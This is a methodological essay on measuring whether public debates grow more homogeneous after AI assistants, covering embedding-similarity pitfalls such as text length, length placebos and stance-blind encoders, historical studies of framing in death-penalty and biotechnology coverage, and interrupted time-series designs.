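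Longer texts can have a higher cosine without being more related. An embedding can be treated as a part common to all texts plus a part specific to the text. Suppose the common part has a squared length of 1, each specific part has a squared length of 0.1, and the specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of 1/1.1 = 0.91. Encoders often embed a text by averaging over its words, whose peculiarities cancel out more in longer texts. If this halves the squared length of the specific parts, the cosine rises to 1/1.05 = 0.95.

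Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the main cause is variety within a text, not length itself. They show how far an averaged embedding lies from the k sentences behind it:

distance from the sentences = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × distance between the sentences)

Both distances are averages of 1 minus the cosine. If an op-ed makes five points that are each 0.8 from the others, its embedding is 0.4 from each point. If the points are only 0.2 apart, the embedding is 0.08 from each. An op-ed with many different arguments therefore tends to end up near the middle, close to other op-eds with many different arguments. If writers went from five arguments each to one each, their op-eds might appear to move apart, which could mislead a study of narrowing.

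But length can also affect similarity when it adds no variety. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine similarity of 0.06. Repeating each question many times raised it to 0.42.

Liu and Shu measured the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 long Reddit comments to different lengths. They used DeBERTa and two encoders trained to compare texts, BGE and mpnet.

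| Encoder | Mean cosine of random comments | Same comments, cut to 10 words and to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.92 | 0.904 and 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.52 | 0.452 and 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.11 | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend |

DeBERTa's increase of 0.064 is eight times the break that Liu reported. BGE's increase is even larger, so an encoder trained to compare texts isn't necessarily safe.

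### The length placebo

The truncation test shows that length could produce a break, but not how much of this break it produced. To estimate that share, Liu and Shu used a length placebo: they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month, and repeated the whole analysis. The replacements match the originals in length but not in topic, author or date, so any trend that remains comes from length.

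For right-wing users in r/AskConservatives, the placebo scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. They also reproduced 81% of the difference between these users and left-wing users in r/AskALiberal, which had been the main finding. The remaining 19% was not distinguishable from zero.

Short comments from 2019 and 2024 may still differ in content, so Liu and Shu also ran a stricter test. They took 8,000 long comments and cut them to match the lengths of each group's comments in each month. The content was then the same for every simulated group in every month, and the simulation still produced 78% of the difference.

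They also simulated two groups whose content never changed, but one group's comments got shorter for two years before their length levelled off. A 40–50% decline in length was enough to produce a false break as large as the reported one. Even with no change in length, 10–15% of the simulations gave a significant result at the 5% level, so the test was also too lenient.

### Measuring the comments again

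For the new analysis, Liu embedded all the comments with mpnet and divided them into five length bands, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. Liu then calculated the mean pairwise similarity within each band and weighted the five results equally in the average, so that a month with more short comments wouldn't score lower for that reason alone. A length placebo for this measure had a correlation of only 0.17 with the real scores.

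The table gives the change in level in December 2022, in standard deviations (SD) of each group's monthly scores before that date. Positive values mean that comments became more alike.

| Group | Original measure, trend from 2019 | Corrected measure, trend from 2019 | Corrected measure, trend from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, r/AskConservatives | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Left, r/AskConservatives | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
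| Right, r/AskALiberal | 1.33 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Left, r/AskALiberal | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.21 |

For right-wing users in r/AskConservatives, the corrected shift over the original period is 0.13 SD, with a 95% interval (−0.21 to 0.48) that includes zero. The upper end of the interval is half the original estimate, and the design probably could not have detected a shift much smaller than 0.48 SD. Without the length bands, mpnet would still have given a significant shift of 0.42 SD, so a better encoder alone would not have solved the problem.

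The results in the last column, where the earlier trend starts in 2021, are less reassuring. Both groups in r/AskConservatives show significant shifts, but only the left's, which is larger, remains significant after a correction for the number of tests. Something may have changed in that forum, but it wasn't specific to conservatives, and a trend fitted to less than two years of data is a weak basis for judging the next three years.

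The date of ChatGPT's release was also unremarkable. Liu tried each of the more than 2,000 days from April 2019 to October 2025 as the cutoff. The right-wing shift on the ChatGPT date ranked at the 64th percentile, and the difference between right and left ranked at the 60th, so about four in ten dates gave a larger difference. A similar test in the original study had put the date at the 50th percentile, but Liu had kept the claim anyway.

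Individual writers didn't become more typical of their group either. Liu compared each author's comments with those of the rest of the group in the same month. After 2022, the same authors wrote slightly less like their group in three of the four groups, with no change in the fourth.

### A convergence before ChatGPT

The only change that remained after the corrections was that the left and the right had moved closer together. Liu measured this as the squared distance between the two camps' centroids within each length band. Between 2019 and 2022, the distance fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018 among users of r/AskConservatives and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 among users of r/AskALiberal. The convergence was complete before ChatGPT arrived, and afterwards the distance stayed flat in one forum and rose slightly in the other. Length can't explain the convergence, since a length placebo gave distances below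 0.001 in every year.

The distances between the camps were small from the start. Two random comments have a mean cosine of 0.11, which gives a squared distance of about 1.8, more than a hundred times the largest distance between the camps. Most of the variation was therefore always within each camp. Still, the camps became noticeably harder to tell apart. Liu and Shu trained a classifier to distinguish left-wing from right-wing comments, and its score in r/AskConservatives fell from 0.69 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. They did not test why the camps converged. The camps may have started to agree more, or just to answer more of the same questions.

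The convergence shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Someone who compared 2019 with 2025 would have found that left and right had grown more alike, and might have attributed the change to ChatGPT, even though it had ended by the time ChatGPT was released.

### Stack Exchange and other studies at risk

Liu and Shu found the same fault in 575,000 answers posted from 2018 to March 2024 on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Measured with DeBERTa, answers on two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, appeared to become more alike by 1.62 and 1.63 SD after ChatGPT's release. The length placebo rose even more, by 1.90 and 2.09 SD. Answers had grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. With length taken into account, no encoder showed answers on the technical sites becoming more alike.

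The false break appeared on Reddit because comments stopped getting shorter, and on Stack Exchange because answers got longer. The direction of the error also depends on the encoder. With mpnet, similarity on Stack Exchange fell with length up to about 40 words, so length would push the result the other way. Researchers can't predict the direction, and assistants may change the length of people's texts.

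Liu and Shu then looked for other studies that measured homogenization with embeddings and rated the risk that text length had affected the results. They rated 4 of the 19 studies that did not compare periods at medium risk or higher, and 6 of the 12 that did. Those 6 include a paper by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues on admissions essays from different application years. Liu and Shu could not verify a correction for length in any of the 12. The ratings are their own judgment and show only that the conditions for the error were present. Finding out whether a particular result is wrong requires running a placebo on its data.

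### Doshi and Hauser's stories

The best-known experiment on assistants and similarity passed this test. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. On average, they rated stories by writers with access to ideas as more novel and better suited to publication, and less creative writers gained the most.

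The stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its condition. On a 100-point scale, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one idea from GPT-4 and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone. Access to the ideas was random, so differences between the writers can't explain the result. It may not apply to op-eds, however, because GPT-4 gave the fiction writers a plot to build on, while someone writing an op-ed usually has a position already.

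Liu and Shu used their three encoders to repeat the comparison between stories written with one AI idea and stories written with none. The effect appeared with all three, even DeBERTa, because every writer had the same length instructions and the conditions ran at the same time. Stories with AI ideas were 10–17% longer, and controlling for length weakened the effect with DeBERTa but didn't remove it.

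They then subtracted the average embedding of all texts from each embedding (centring) and scaled each result back to length 1 (renormalising), a common remedy for embeddings that all point the same way. This reversed the effect with every encoder. Stories with an AI idea looked less alike than stories without one, by 0.23 to 0.39 SD.

A map shows how this can happen. The average of all the stories is at the centre. The AI-assisted stories are all 1 km to the west, half of them 1.5 km north and half 1.5 km south. The human stories are 2 km to the east, half of them 2 km north and half 2 km south. There are twice as many AI-assisted stories, which keeps the average at the centre. The two clusters of AI-assisted stories are 3 km apart and the two human clusters are 4 km apart, so the AI-assisted stories are more alike. But renormalising discards each story's distance from the centre and keeps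 only its direction. Seen from the centre, the AI-assisted clusters are 113 degrees apart and the human ones 90, so the human stories now seem more alike.

The real data had the same pattern, because AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average and made up two thirds of the total. When Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the centroid of the others in its condition, without renormalising, the effect returned to its original direction, with a size of 0.29 to 0.52 SD. A study of debates faces the same risk if one period has more texts than another, or texts that lie closer to the overall average.

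### When a shared topic looks like a shared opinion

People who discuss the same news use the same names and words, so their texts lie close together even when they disagree. Liu and Shu tested how much this matters with 30 US political events chosen in advance, from the first impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump to the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. To isolate the effect of the news, they compared only comments from different threads. In the week of an event and the week after, similarity rose in both camps of both forums by 1.3 to 2.1 times its typical weekly deviation, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. None of 500 sets of randomly chosen weeks showed a rise as large.

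To separate the topic from the rest, they then found the direction in which each week's comments varied most, which they took to represent the main topic, and removed it from the embeddings. Similarity no longer rose after events, and it didn't rise among comments in the same thread either, where people were already discussing the same thing. So people wrote about the same subject during these events but didn't treat it more similarly.

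The largest jump in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and the next largest came in the summer and autumn of 2024. A study that compares the years before and after ChatGPT would count these jumps as evidence of homogenization.

Newspapers also narrowed in this way long before assistants existed. Zarcone and colleagues calculated spectral entropy for about 600,000 articles in the Italian daily *La Repubblica* from 1985 to 2000. Entropy was lowest in August 1990 and February 1991, during the Gulf crisis and war, and in April 1999, during the Kosovo War. They interpret this as war crowding out other topics. The arguments in articles about the wars may have been as varied as ever.

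A study of a single issue avoids part of this problem, because all its texts share a subject. But events within the debate can still make texts look alike. In the debate over AI-written op-eds, for example, if a newspaper fires a columnist for using AI, most op-eds that week will mention the columnist and look alike whatever they argue. Removing the main direction would be risky here, because in a debate on one issue that direction may well separate the two sides, and removing it could then hide a real narrowing of positions. Comparing op-eds that respond to the same event is safer, much as Liu and Shu compared comments within a thread.

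The mix of authors also affects measured similarity. In r/AskConservatives, even the corrected similarity of right-wing comments fell by 0.0056 between 2019–20 and 2021–22. Less than a third of that drop came from unrelated comments growing less alike. The rest came from a few busy authors and threads making up a smaller share of the forum as it grew.

### Checks to run before reporting a trend

Before calculating any trend, a researcher should use the chosen encoder to measure the similarity between random pairs of texts. If unrelated op-eds score 0.9, the researcher needs another encoder. Liu and Shu recommend using encoders trained to compare texts and reporting results from several of them.

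Researchers should also test what the encoder responds to. Burtch (2026) did this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, a study of 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on the data-science site Kaggle. Burtch wrote test programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. A representation based on word counts grouped the test programs by naming style, while an embedding grouped them by method. After ChatGPT's release, the real programs grew more alike by word counts but not by the embedding. From the word counts alone, Burtch might have concluded that people were solving problems in the same way, when they were mostly writing up different solutions in the same style. A researcher studying op-eds could write a similar test set of five arguments, each written in five styles, and reject any encoder that groups them by style.

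The next step is to control for length. Measuring similarity within length bands works well for large forums but needs a lot of text. Liu required at least five comments in each of five bands, or 25 texts per group and month, and many debates on new issues won't have that many op-eds. With fewer texts, it is simpler to compare op-eds of about the same length. Length also affects how much of a text is embedded. Liu's settings covered the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for 98% of the comments but only about the first quarter of an 800-word op-ed. Embedding each paragraph or argument separately avoids this and also keeps an op-ed's different arguments from being averaged together.

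The next step is the length placebo, which takes almost no extra computation because it reuses the embeddings. If the placebo shows the same trend as the real texts, the trend comes from length. Liu and Shu advise publishing the placebo result next to the main result. They also suggest running the analysis on simulated texts whose content doesn't change, to see how often it finds a trend that isn't there.

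A researcher should avoid renormalising after centring, leave out pairs of texts by the same author, and report how the result changes with the starting year. Liu has said the placebo should have come before the first regression.

### Close together on opposite sides

Even a study that passes all these checks can't show from dispersion alone whether people agree. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) give the example of an answer to a survey on abortion that included "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". They reversed the opinion by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and also reworded the original answer without changing its opinion. A standard encoder gave the original a similarity of 0.87 with the reversed version and 0.82 with the reworded one.

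Suppose 100 op-eds were 50 copies of each of the first two of these texts. Their mean pairwise similarity would be 0.93, even though the debate is evenly split. If 100 people instead all held the same opinion but each worded it differently, with a similarity of 0.82 between any two texts, this measure would rate their debate as more diverse than the split one.

Blair and colleagues tested 875 such cases, which they made from real participants' comments. Random guessing would have been right half the time. mpnet picked the text with the same opinion in only 8.2% of cases and BGE in 6.3%, because they matched texts by wording. These cases were deliberately hard, and both encoders were right almost 60% of the time with real statements, where people who agree also tend to use similar words. Embeddings therefore contain some information about opinion, but it depends on wording, and assistants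 may change how wording relates to opinion.

Telling the encoder what to look for doesn't solve the problem. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed encoders to find arguments for or against a claim. Of the arguments returned by the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2%, but on another set of arguments it more than doubled the number returned that were about the wrong claim.

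Blair and colleagues had more success when they used participants' votes on other people's statements to find the few directions in the embeddings that reflect opinion on that topic, and ignored the rest. In the abortion example, similarity with the same opinion rose to 0.99 and similarity with the opposite opinion fell to −0.74. A researcher studying op-eds has no votes but could hand-code positions instead, though every issue would need new coding.

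The corrected Reddit result has the same limitation. Of the three encoders, mpnet was the least affected by length, but it also scored the opposite opinion as closer in 92% of Blair and colleagues' hard cases. If right-wing users had stopped making half their arguments after 2022 but kept discussing the same topics in equally varied words, Liu's measure would hardly have changed.

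## How debates consolidate without assistants

Debates narrowed, widened and changed subject long before assistants existed. On Reddit, for example, the left and right had already finished converging when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Studies of older issues show many cases of consolidation, but they don't show that debates narrow steadily from the time an issue appears.

### Ordinary causes of narrowing

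Some arguments disappear because people refute them. Suppose a columnist defends AI-written op-eds by arguing that readers can always recognise them, and a newspaper then shows that its readers can't. Most writers will probably drop the argument. Before they do, the debate may widen a little because the rebuttal adds a new argument.

Parties, companies and government agencies also adopt a position and repeat it, and journalists may follow them. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists treat the range of views among public officials as the range worth reporting. As Tromble and Meffert (2016) explain in *The Life and Death of Frames*, this "indexing hypothesis" predicts that the media will repeat the officials' view when they agree and report the dispute when they don't. If that is right, news coverage can narrow as soon as officials agree, even if the public is as divided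 as before.

Outlets copy one another. Nisbet and Huge note in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (2006) that editors at regional outlets often defer to elite newspapers and newswires. Copying is hard to prove from the coverage alone, because outlets also react to the same events.

A law or ruling can settle a question. In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration approved milk from cows treated with a genetically engineered growth hormone and ruled that social and economic effects could not count in decisions on approval or labelling. People could still argue that the hormone would hurt small farms, but they had less reason to, because the argument could no longer change the agency's decision. A ruling can also start a debate, as when the Supreme Court struck down state death penalty laws in 1972 and legislators had to argue about new ones.

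Finally, public attention falls, so fewer people write about the issue and fewer make unusual arguments. The smaller samples also make the debate look narrower than it is.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how attention falls comes from Anthony Downs, who in 1972 used ecology to illustrate a pattern in American public concern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages:

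1. The problem exists, but the public pays little attention.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise what significant progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue enters a "post-problem" stage.

An event usually triggers the second stage. Later the media run out of dramatic material and turn to newer issues, but the agencies and programmes created in the meantime remain. An issue that has been through the cycle is more likely to attract attention again than one that hasn't.

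*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* reports that government reorganisation in a policy area peaks during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Officials therefore settle on rules at about the time the public loses interest, which makes it hard to separate the two as causes of narrowing.

According to Nisbet and Huge, the main criticisms of Downs's cycle are that it lacks a mechanism, leaves out competition from other issues, and ignores how people define the issue. The last omission matters most here because Downs described how much attention an issue gets, which doesn't determine how many frames or arguments people use.

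A surge in attention can make coverage more uniform. In *Framing Matters*, Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018) examined news about surveillance after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government spying. Of 72 articles on surveillance from 2014, 67 were about Snowden. They report that articles are more alike during such a surge, and fewer and less alike afterwards. They compared word frequencies, so the similarity may reflect a shared subject more than shared arguments. A debate could also have fewer arguments after a surge even if its articles differ more from one another.

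### Plant biotechnology from 1978 to 2004

Nisbet and Huge studied how frames change over the attention cycle, using 767 articles on plant biotechnology from the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*. They scored nine frames in each article as absent (0), present (1) or the main focus (2), then averaged the scores within each of six policy stages.

Coverage first peaked in 1987, when the two papers printed 31 articles, then fell to fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s. It reached its highest level in 2000, when environmental groups found StarLink, a genetically modified corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells.

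| Frame | Average score, 1980–87 | Highest later score given |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | 1.48 | Lower in every later stage |
| Scientific uncertainty | 1.17 | 1.05 (2000–02) |
| Political strategy and conflict | 0.22 | 0.63 (2003–04) |
| Ethics and morality | 0.02 | 0.38 (2003–04) |

The biotechnology debate began with technical frames and almost no ethics, and later included more of both ethics and political conflict. *Structuring public debate on biotechnology* (1994) similarly reports that institutional sources dominated the early coverage and that newspapers dealt with only a narrow range of issues. Because a new issue can start with few frames and gain more, a narrow first month in a debate that began after 2022 isn't evidence of an effect of assistants.

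Nisbet and Huge trace the narrow start of the debate over genetically modified products to decisions by government agencies. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate these products by what they contained rather than how companies made them, and left the matter to existing agencies. Scientists, industry and regulators then argued mostly about short-term risks to health and the environment. In Europe, consumer, labour and environmental groups took part in the decisions, so social and economic effects carried much more weight.

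They also argue that technical frames kept public attention low. Low attention could equally have led to technical frames, since an issue that attracts little attention is left to science and business reporters, who write about it in technical terms. The mix of texts also changed. Letters to the editor made up more than a quarter of the coverage in 1998–99, and editors tend to leave ethics to the opinion pages. Some of the growth in ethical framing may therefore come from a larger share of opinion pieces, so a study of narrowing should analyse news and opinion separately.

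### Listing every argument about the death penalty

Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun followed a single debate, over the US death penalty, for much longer. Their study covers all 3,939 items that the *New York Times* Index listed under "capital punishment" from 1960 to 2005. *The Shifting Terms of Debate*, a draft chapter of their book, explains how they coded the items.

They began with books, articles and conversations with activists, and listed every argument they could find for or against the death penalty. The final list has 65 entries in seven groups: efficacy, morality, fairness, constitutionality, cost, method of execution and international issues. Each has a numbered code. For example, 101 is "deters crime", 110 is "does not deter crime" and 317 is the argument that a system run by people will convict some who are innocent. No entry refers to a particular person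 or period, so in principle anyone could have made each argument in any year.

Two coders read the Index's abstract of each article, which is usually a few sentences long, and recorded every argument in it. When both coded the same abstracts independently, they agreed on the group about 98% of the time and on the exact argument 92% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

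The coders found 4,543 arguments, only slightly more than one per abstract. Since an abstract gives only an article's main point, the study can show which arguments dominated but probably misses many that writers made in passing. The list also has catch-all codes, such as "other anti-death penalty fairness arguments". These codes account for about 23% of the fairness arguments and 35% of the moral ones, so the study could have missed new arguments that appeared and then disappeared within them.

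Constitutionality was the most common theme, with 1,467 stories, followed by fairness with 1,099 and morality with 622. Morality was prominent from 1972 to 1978, when the courts were deciding whether to allow the death penalty at all, and much less so afterwards. Fairness hardly appeared before the 1980s, but in 2000 it appeared in 135 of 235 stories.

### Finding arguments that travel together

Counts show how often people make an argument, but not whether they connect it with others. *An Evolutionary Factor Analysis Approach to the Study of Issue-Definition* (Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, 2004) presents a method for finding groups of arguments that rise and fall together, and applies it to coverage up to 2002.

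1. Count how often each argument appears in each year.
2. Take a window of five years, such as 1990–94, and leave out any argument that appears in fewer than five abstracts in it.
3. Run a factor analysis, which looks for a few patterns of rises and falls (factors) that account for the changes in all the counts. Each argument gets a loading between −1 and 1 on each factor, which shows how closely it follows that pattern.
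4. Keep the arguments with loadings of at least 0.90 in either direction. Those with positive loadings on a factor form one frame, and those with negative loadings form another.
5. Move the window forward by a year and repeat.
6. Keep a frame if its arguments group together again within the next two windows. Its members can change over time, as new arguments join and old ones drop out.
7. Weight each frame by multiplying each argument's loading by its count and adding up the results.

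Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance which arguments belong together. An argument about racial bias can join a frame about legal procedure in one decade and a frame about wrongful convictions in the next. In *Innocence, Resonance, and Old Arguments Made New Again* (2008), Baumgartner and colleagues set out to measure how often people use a frame's arguments, how much they use them together, and how long the frame lasts.

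However, five yearly counts are very little data for a factor analysis. Two unrelated series of five numbers have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 2% of the time. Thirty arguments form 435 pairs, so about eight pairs would correlate this strongly by chance. Requiring a frame to recur helps less than it might, because consecutive windows share four of their five years. Baumgartner and colleagues report that three or four factors explained all the variation in each full window, but four factors can always explain all the variation in five data points.

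Their main conclusions don't depend on the factor analysis, since the plain counts show the same overall shift from morality and constitutionality to fairness. The factor analysis is most useful for cases like the argument that the death penalty is racist. That argument peaked in 1987, in 1994 and in the late 1990s, at almost the same level each time. It rose largely on its own the first two times, but the third time it rose together with other arguments about fairness.

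### How the innocence frame came to dominate

One frame in the death penalty debate is that, whatever one thinks of executions in principle, the justice system makes mistakes and may kill an innocent person. Few of the arguments within this frame were new. People had long pointed to wrongful convictions, poor legal representation and racial bias, but until the mid-1980s fewer than ten stories in a typical year raised questions of innocence, evidence, flaws in the system or the defendant's background. By 2000 these had become parts of a single criticism. The *Times* ran 30 stories on the death penalty in 1996 and 235 in 2000, most of them critical.

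Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun (2007), in *The Discovery of Innocence and the Decline of the Death Penalty*, attribute the speed of this change partly to positive feedback. Early attention to wrongful convictions encouraged students at law and journalism schools to set up "innocence projects". These projects found more innocent people on death row, which brought more attention. Many writers can therefore take up the same argument within a few years without any assistant suggesting it.

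George W. Bush's presidential campaign is another possible explanation, because Bush had approved many executions as governor of Texas. To test it, Baumgartner and colleagues read the full text of all 235 stories from 2000. Only 12% mentioned the election. The eight most prolific reporters wrote just 57 of the stories. Other newspapers changed in the same way. The yearly number of innocence stories in the *Times* correlated at about 0.9 with the average for other major papers, compared with about 0.7 for death penalty stories in general.

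A frame can take over a debate because opponents have no good answer to it. Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun write in *The Decline of the Death Penalty* that the innocence frame "virtually drowned out" competing definitions of the issue. De Boef, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) suggest in *All Frames Are Not Equal* that it met so little resistance because supporters of the death penalty could accept it without giving up their moral beliefs, and because nobody wants to execute innocent people. The coding supports this explanation, as the argument that innocent people may be convicted appears 219 times and the reply that such concerns are overstated appears five times.

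A few frames dominated the debate in the mid-1970s, many shared attention in the late 1980s, and a few dominated again in the late 1990s, so the debate didn't simply narrow with age. Baumgartner and colleagues read this pattern from a graph of the frames' weights, not from a measure such as entropy, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain. But a comparison of 1976 with 1988 would probably have shown that the debate had widened, and a comparison of 1988 with 2000 that it had narrowed. Both narrow periods also coincided with peaks in coverage, which is another reason not to treat falling attention as the main cause of narrowing.

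Whether the debate of 2000 was narrow also depends on whether a researcher counts frames or arguments. Suppose a debate has three equally common frames with two equally common arguments each. Later, one frame accounts for 80% of the texts, spread evenly over ten arguments, and the other two account for 10% each, with one argument apiece. The effective number of frames falls from 3.0 to 1.9, while the effective number of arguments doubles from 6 to 12. Something like this may have happened in the death penalty debate, since the innocence frame absorbed so many older arguments.

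Other debates have changed even faster. De Boef and colleagues describe magazine coverage of pesticides, in which the share of positive stories averaged over 90% from 1900 to 1956. In 1957 alone it dropped from 78% to 36%, and from then until 1990 it averaged 20%. If coverage of an issue had shifted this quickly in 2023, many people would suspect that ChatGPT had caused it.

### How long frames last

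Measuring how quickly frames disappear in the first days of a debate requires more frequent counts than yearly ones. Tromble and Meffert measured this in British coverage of the Danish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad that caused protests around the world in early 2006. They coded every sentence of 139 articles in the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and their Sunday editions for claims about what the problem was, such as "Islam is a violent religion". They counted a claim and its denial as the same frame.

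A study of the debate over the Muhammad cartoons found 54 frames over 54 days. It counted a frame that returned after more than six days' absence as a new run, which gave 82 runs. About 44% of the runs lasted a single day, and the rest lasted between 2 and 28 days. Four frames received substantial attention over a long period: whether the cartoons were offensive, whether they were free speech, whether they showed prejudice against Muslims, and whether the problem was Muslim violence or extremism.

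Dramatic frames lasted longer. In Tromble and Meffert's model, when no Muslim source had put a frame forward and other factors were held constant, the least dramatic frames had a 20% chance of surviving the first day and the most inflammatory had a 73% chance. Frames that appeared more often on a given day were also less likely to disappear. Frames that public officials put forward did not last significantly longer than others, so this case does not support the indexing hypothesis. It isn't a strong test, though, because according to later work on indexing, officials should have less control over the news when it follows a sudden event.

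Some of these frames may have disappeared only from the sample. The two papers printed about 180 claims on the busiest days and none on many later ones. If a frame always makes up 1% of claims, and the claims are independent, it has an 84% chance of appearing among 180 claims but only a 5% chance of appearing among five. It would seem to disappear as coverage fell, even though its share hadn't changed. Part of the turnover is surely real, but a study that compares how long frames last before and after 2022 needs to use debates with similar amounts of coverage.

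### A null model of new arguments

Even if nothing about a debate changes, new arguments become rarer as it goes on, because people have already made the common ones. A simple model shows how much rarer. Suppose that after n texts the number of different arguments is

D(n) = K·n^β

K is the number of arguments in a single text. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new arguments appear as texts accumulate. If β were 1, every text would add as many new arguments as the first, and if it were 0, later texts would add none. Linguists use the same formula, known as Heaps' law, for the number of different words in a growing collection of texts.

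The rate of new arguments per text is the slope of this curve, βK·n^(β−1). With K = 3 and β = 0.5, it is 1.5/√n.

| Texts so far | Different arguments | New arguments per text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 60 | 0.075 |
| 1,600 | 120 | 0.0375 |

Between the 100th text and the 400th, the number of arguments doubles from 30 to 60, while the rate of new arguments halves from 0.15 to 0.075 per text. This happens even though no one has influenced the writers and no argument has gone out of use, so a falling rate of new arguments is not a sign of outside influence.

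Counting new arguments by month makes the fall look steeper, because attention to the issue usually falls too. If 100 op-eds appear in the first month and 20 in the second, the model predicts 30 arguments in the first month and about three new ones in the second. A newspaper reader might easily mistake this drop for a sign that people had stopped thinking for themselves.

A researcher can still test for narrowing by comparing samples of equal size and counting all the different arguments in each, old and new. In this model any 100 texts contain about 30 different arguments, so if the last 100 contain only 20, the debate has narrowed. The running total D(n) can't show this because it never falls. It would still be 30 or more if every writer after the 100th text made the same argument.

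Under the formula, new arguments keep appearing indefinitely, but some debates may have a fixed stock of arguments that people eventually exhaust. In those debates, novelty will fall faster than predicted, even without outside influence. Extraction errors make novelty appear to fall more slowly. If a language model wrongly reports a new argument in 2% of texts, that adds 0.02 to the measured rate throughout. This hardly matters after 100 texts, but after 10,000 the true rate is 0.015, so most of the apparently new arguments would be errors.

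### What older issues can and cannot predict

Researchers can use debates that ended before ChatGPT to estimate how the number of different arguments grows with sample size. They need to code the texts in the same way for every issue, count the different arguments at several sample sizes, and fit K and β. They can also estimate how closely outlets follow one another, and what share of frames disappears within days at a given level of coverage. None of these estimates requires knowing when the next court ruling or scandal will come. The death penalty and cartoon studies can't show whether these quantities are similar across issues, because each study covers only one issue.

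The timing of consolidation varies too much to predict. Peaks of attention came 13 years apart for plant biotechnology and 23 years apart for the death penalty (1977 and 2000), while all the frames in the cartoon controversy came and went within eight weeks. The direction of change also varies, since biotechnology coverage started narrow and gained frames. Sudden shifts like the one on pesticides are rare, and an average rate of narrowing doesn't describe them. Comparing issues of the same age removes some of this variation, but age doesn't determine when a legislature acts or whether someone finds a frame that opponents can't answer.

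The published cases also make a poor sample. Sheshadri and colleagues chose smoking, obesity and gay rights because earlier researchers had found that the framing of these issues had changed, and the death penalty and pesticides are well known for the same reason. Issues whose framing barely changed attract fewer studies. A baseline built from the famous cases would exaggerate how much debates ordinarily change, and could hide a real effect of assistants.

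A usable baseline would therefore include ordinary issues and report the spread between them as well as the average. Suppose a set of older debates all had 30 arguments after 100 texts, with values of β between 0.4 and 0.6 and an average of 0.5. After 400 texts, they would have between 52 and 69 arguments. A 2026 debate that grew from 30 arguments to 54 over the same number of texts would be below the 60 that the average β predicts, but within the range of the older debates.

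## Comparing debates from before and after 2022

Researchers can compare debates from before and after AI assistants arrived in two ways. They can follow one long-running issue, such as gun control, through late 2022 and check whether its trend changed. Or they can compare issues that arose before 2022 with issues that arose afterwards, matched by issue age, the time since an issue first passed a fixed threshold of public attention. Only the second method covers new issues, but it takes far more work, and nobody seems to have used it yet.

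### Following one issue through late 2022

Researchers who follow one issue usually fit an interrupted time series. This regression puts one straight line through the months before an event and another through the months after it:

y_t = α + βt + γ·post_t + δ·post_t·(t − T) + ε_t

Here y_t is the measured range of debate in month t, such as the effective number of frames. T is the month of the event, and post_t is 0 before it and 1 from then on. α is the starting level, β is the trend before the event, γ is the jump at the event, δ is the change in trend afterwards, and ε_t is the variation that the two trend lines don't explain.

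Suppose op-eds on gun control had 8.0 effective frames in January 2018 and lost 0.02 a month through December 2024, with no change when ChatGPT appeared. The average would be 7.42 frames before December 2022 and 6.58 from then on. Comparing only the averages would suggest an 11% narrowing, but the regression would give zero for both γ and δ because the later months continue the earlier trend. If assistants had instead removed half a frame in December 2022 and another 0.01 each month after that, the debate would have 5.60 frames in December 2024 instead of 6.34.

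Neighbouring months aren't independent, since many of the same writers are responding to the same news. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this, which makes chance movements look significant. In the Reddit reanalysis, Liu used Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between months that are up to six months apart.

The main weakness is the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. Suppose a debate gained a frame every year until mid-2022 and then ran out of new ones. The later months would fall below the projected line, and the regression would show a narrowing even though no frame had disappeared. The false result on Reddit also came from a trend that had levelled off.

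A comparison group doesn't remove the problem, because the researcher still has to make an assumption about the two groups' trends. The difference between right-wing and left-wing users' shifts was 0.04 standard deviations (SD) when Liu allowed the groups separate earlier trends, but −2.61 SD and highly significant when the model used one trend for both. The data couldn't show which assumption was right.

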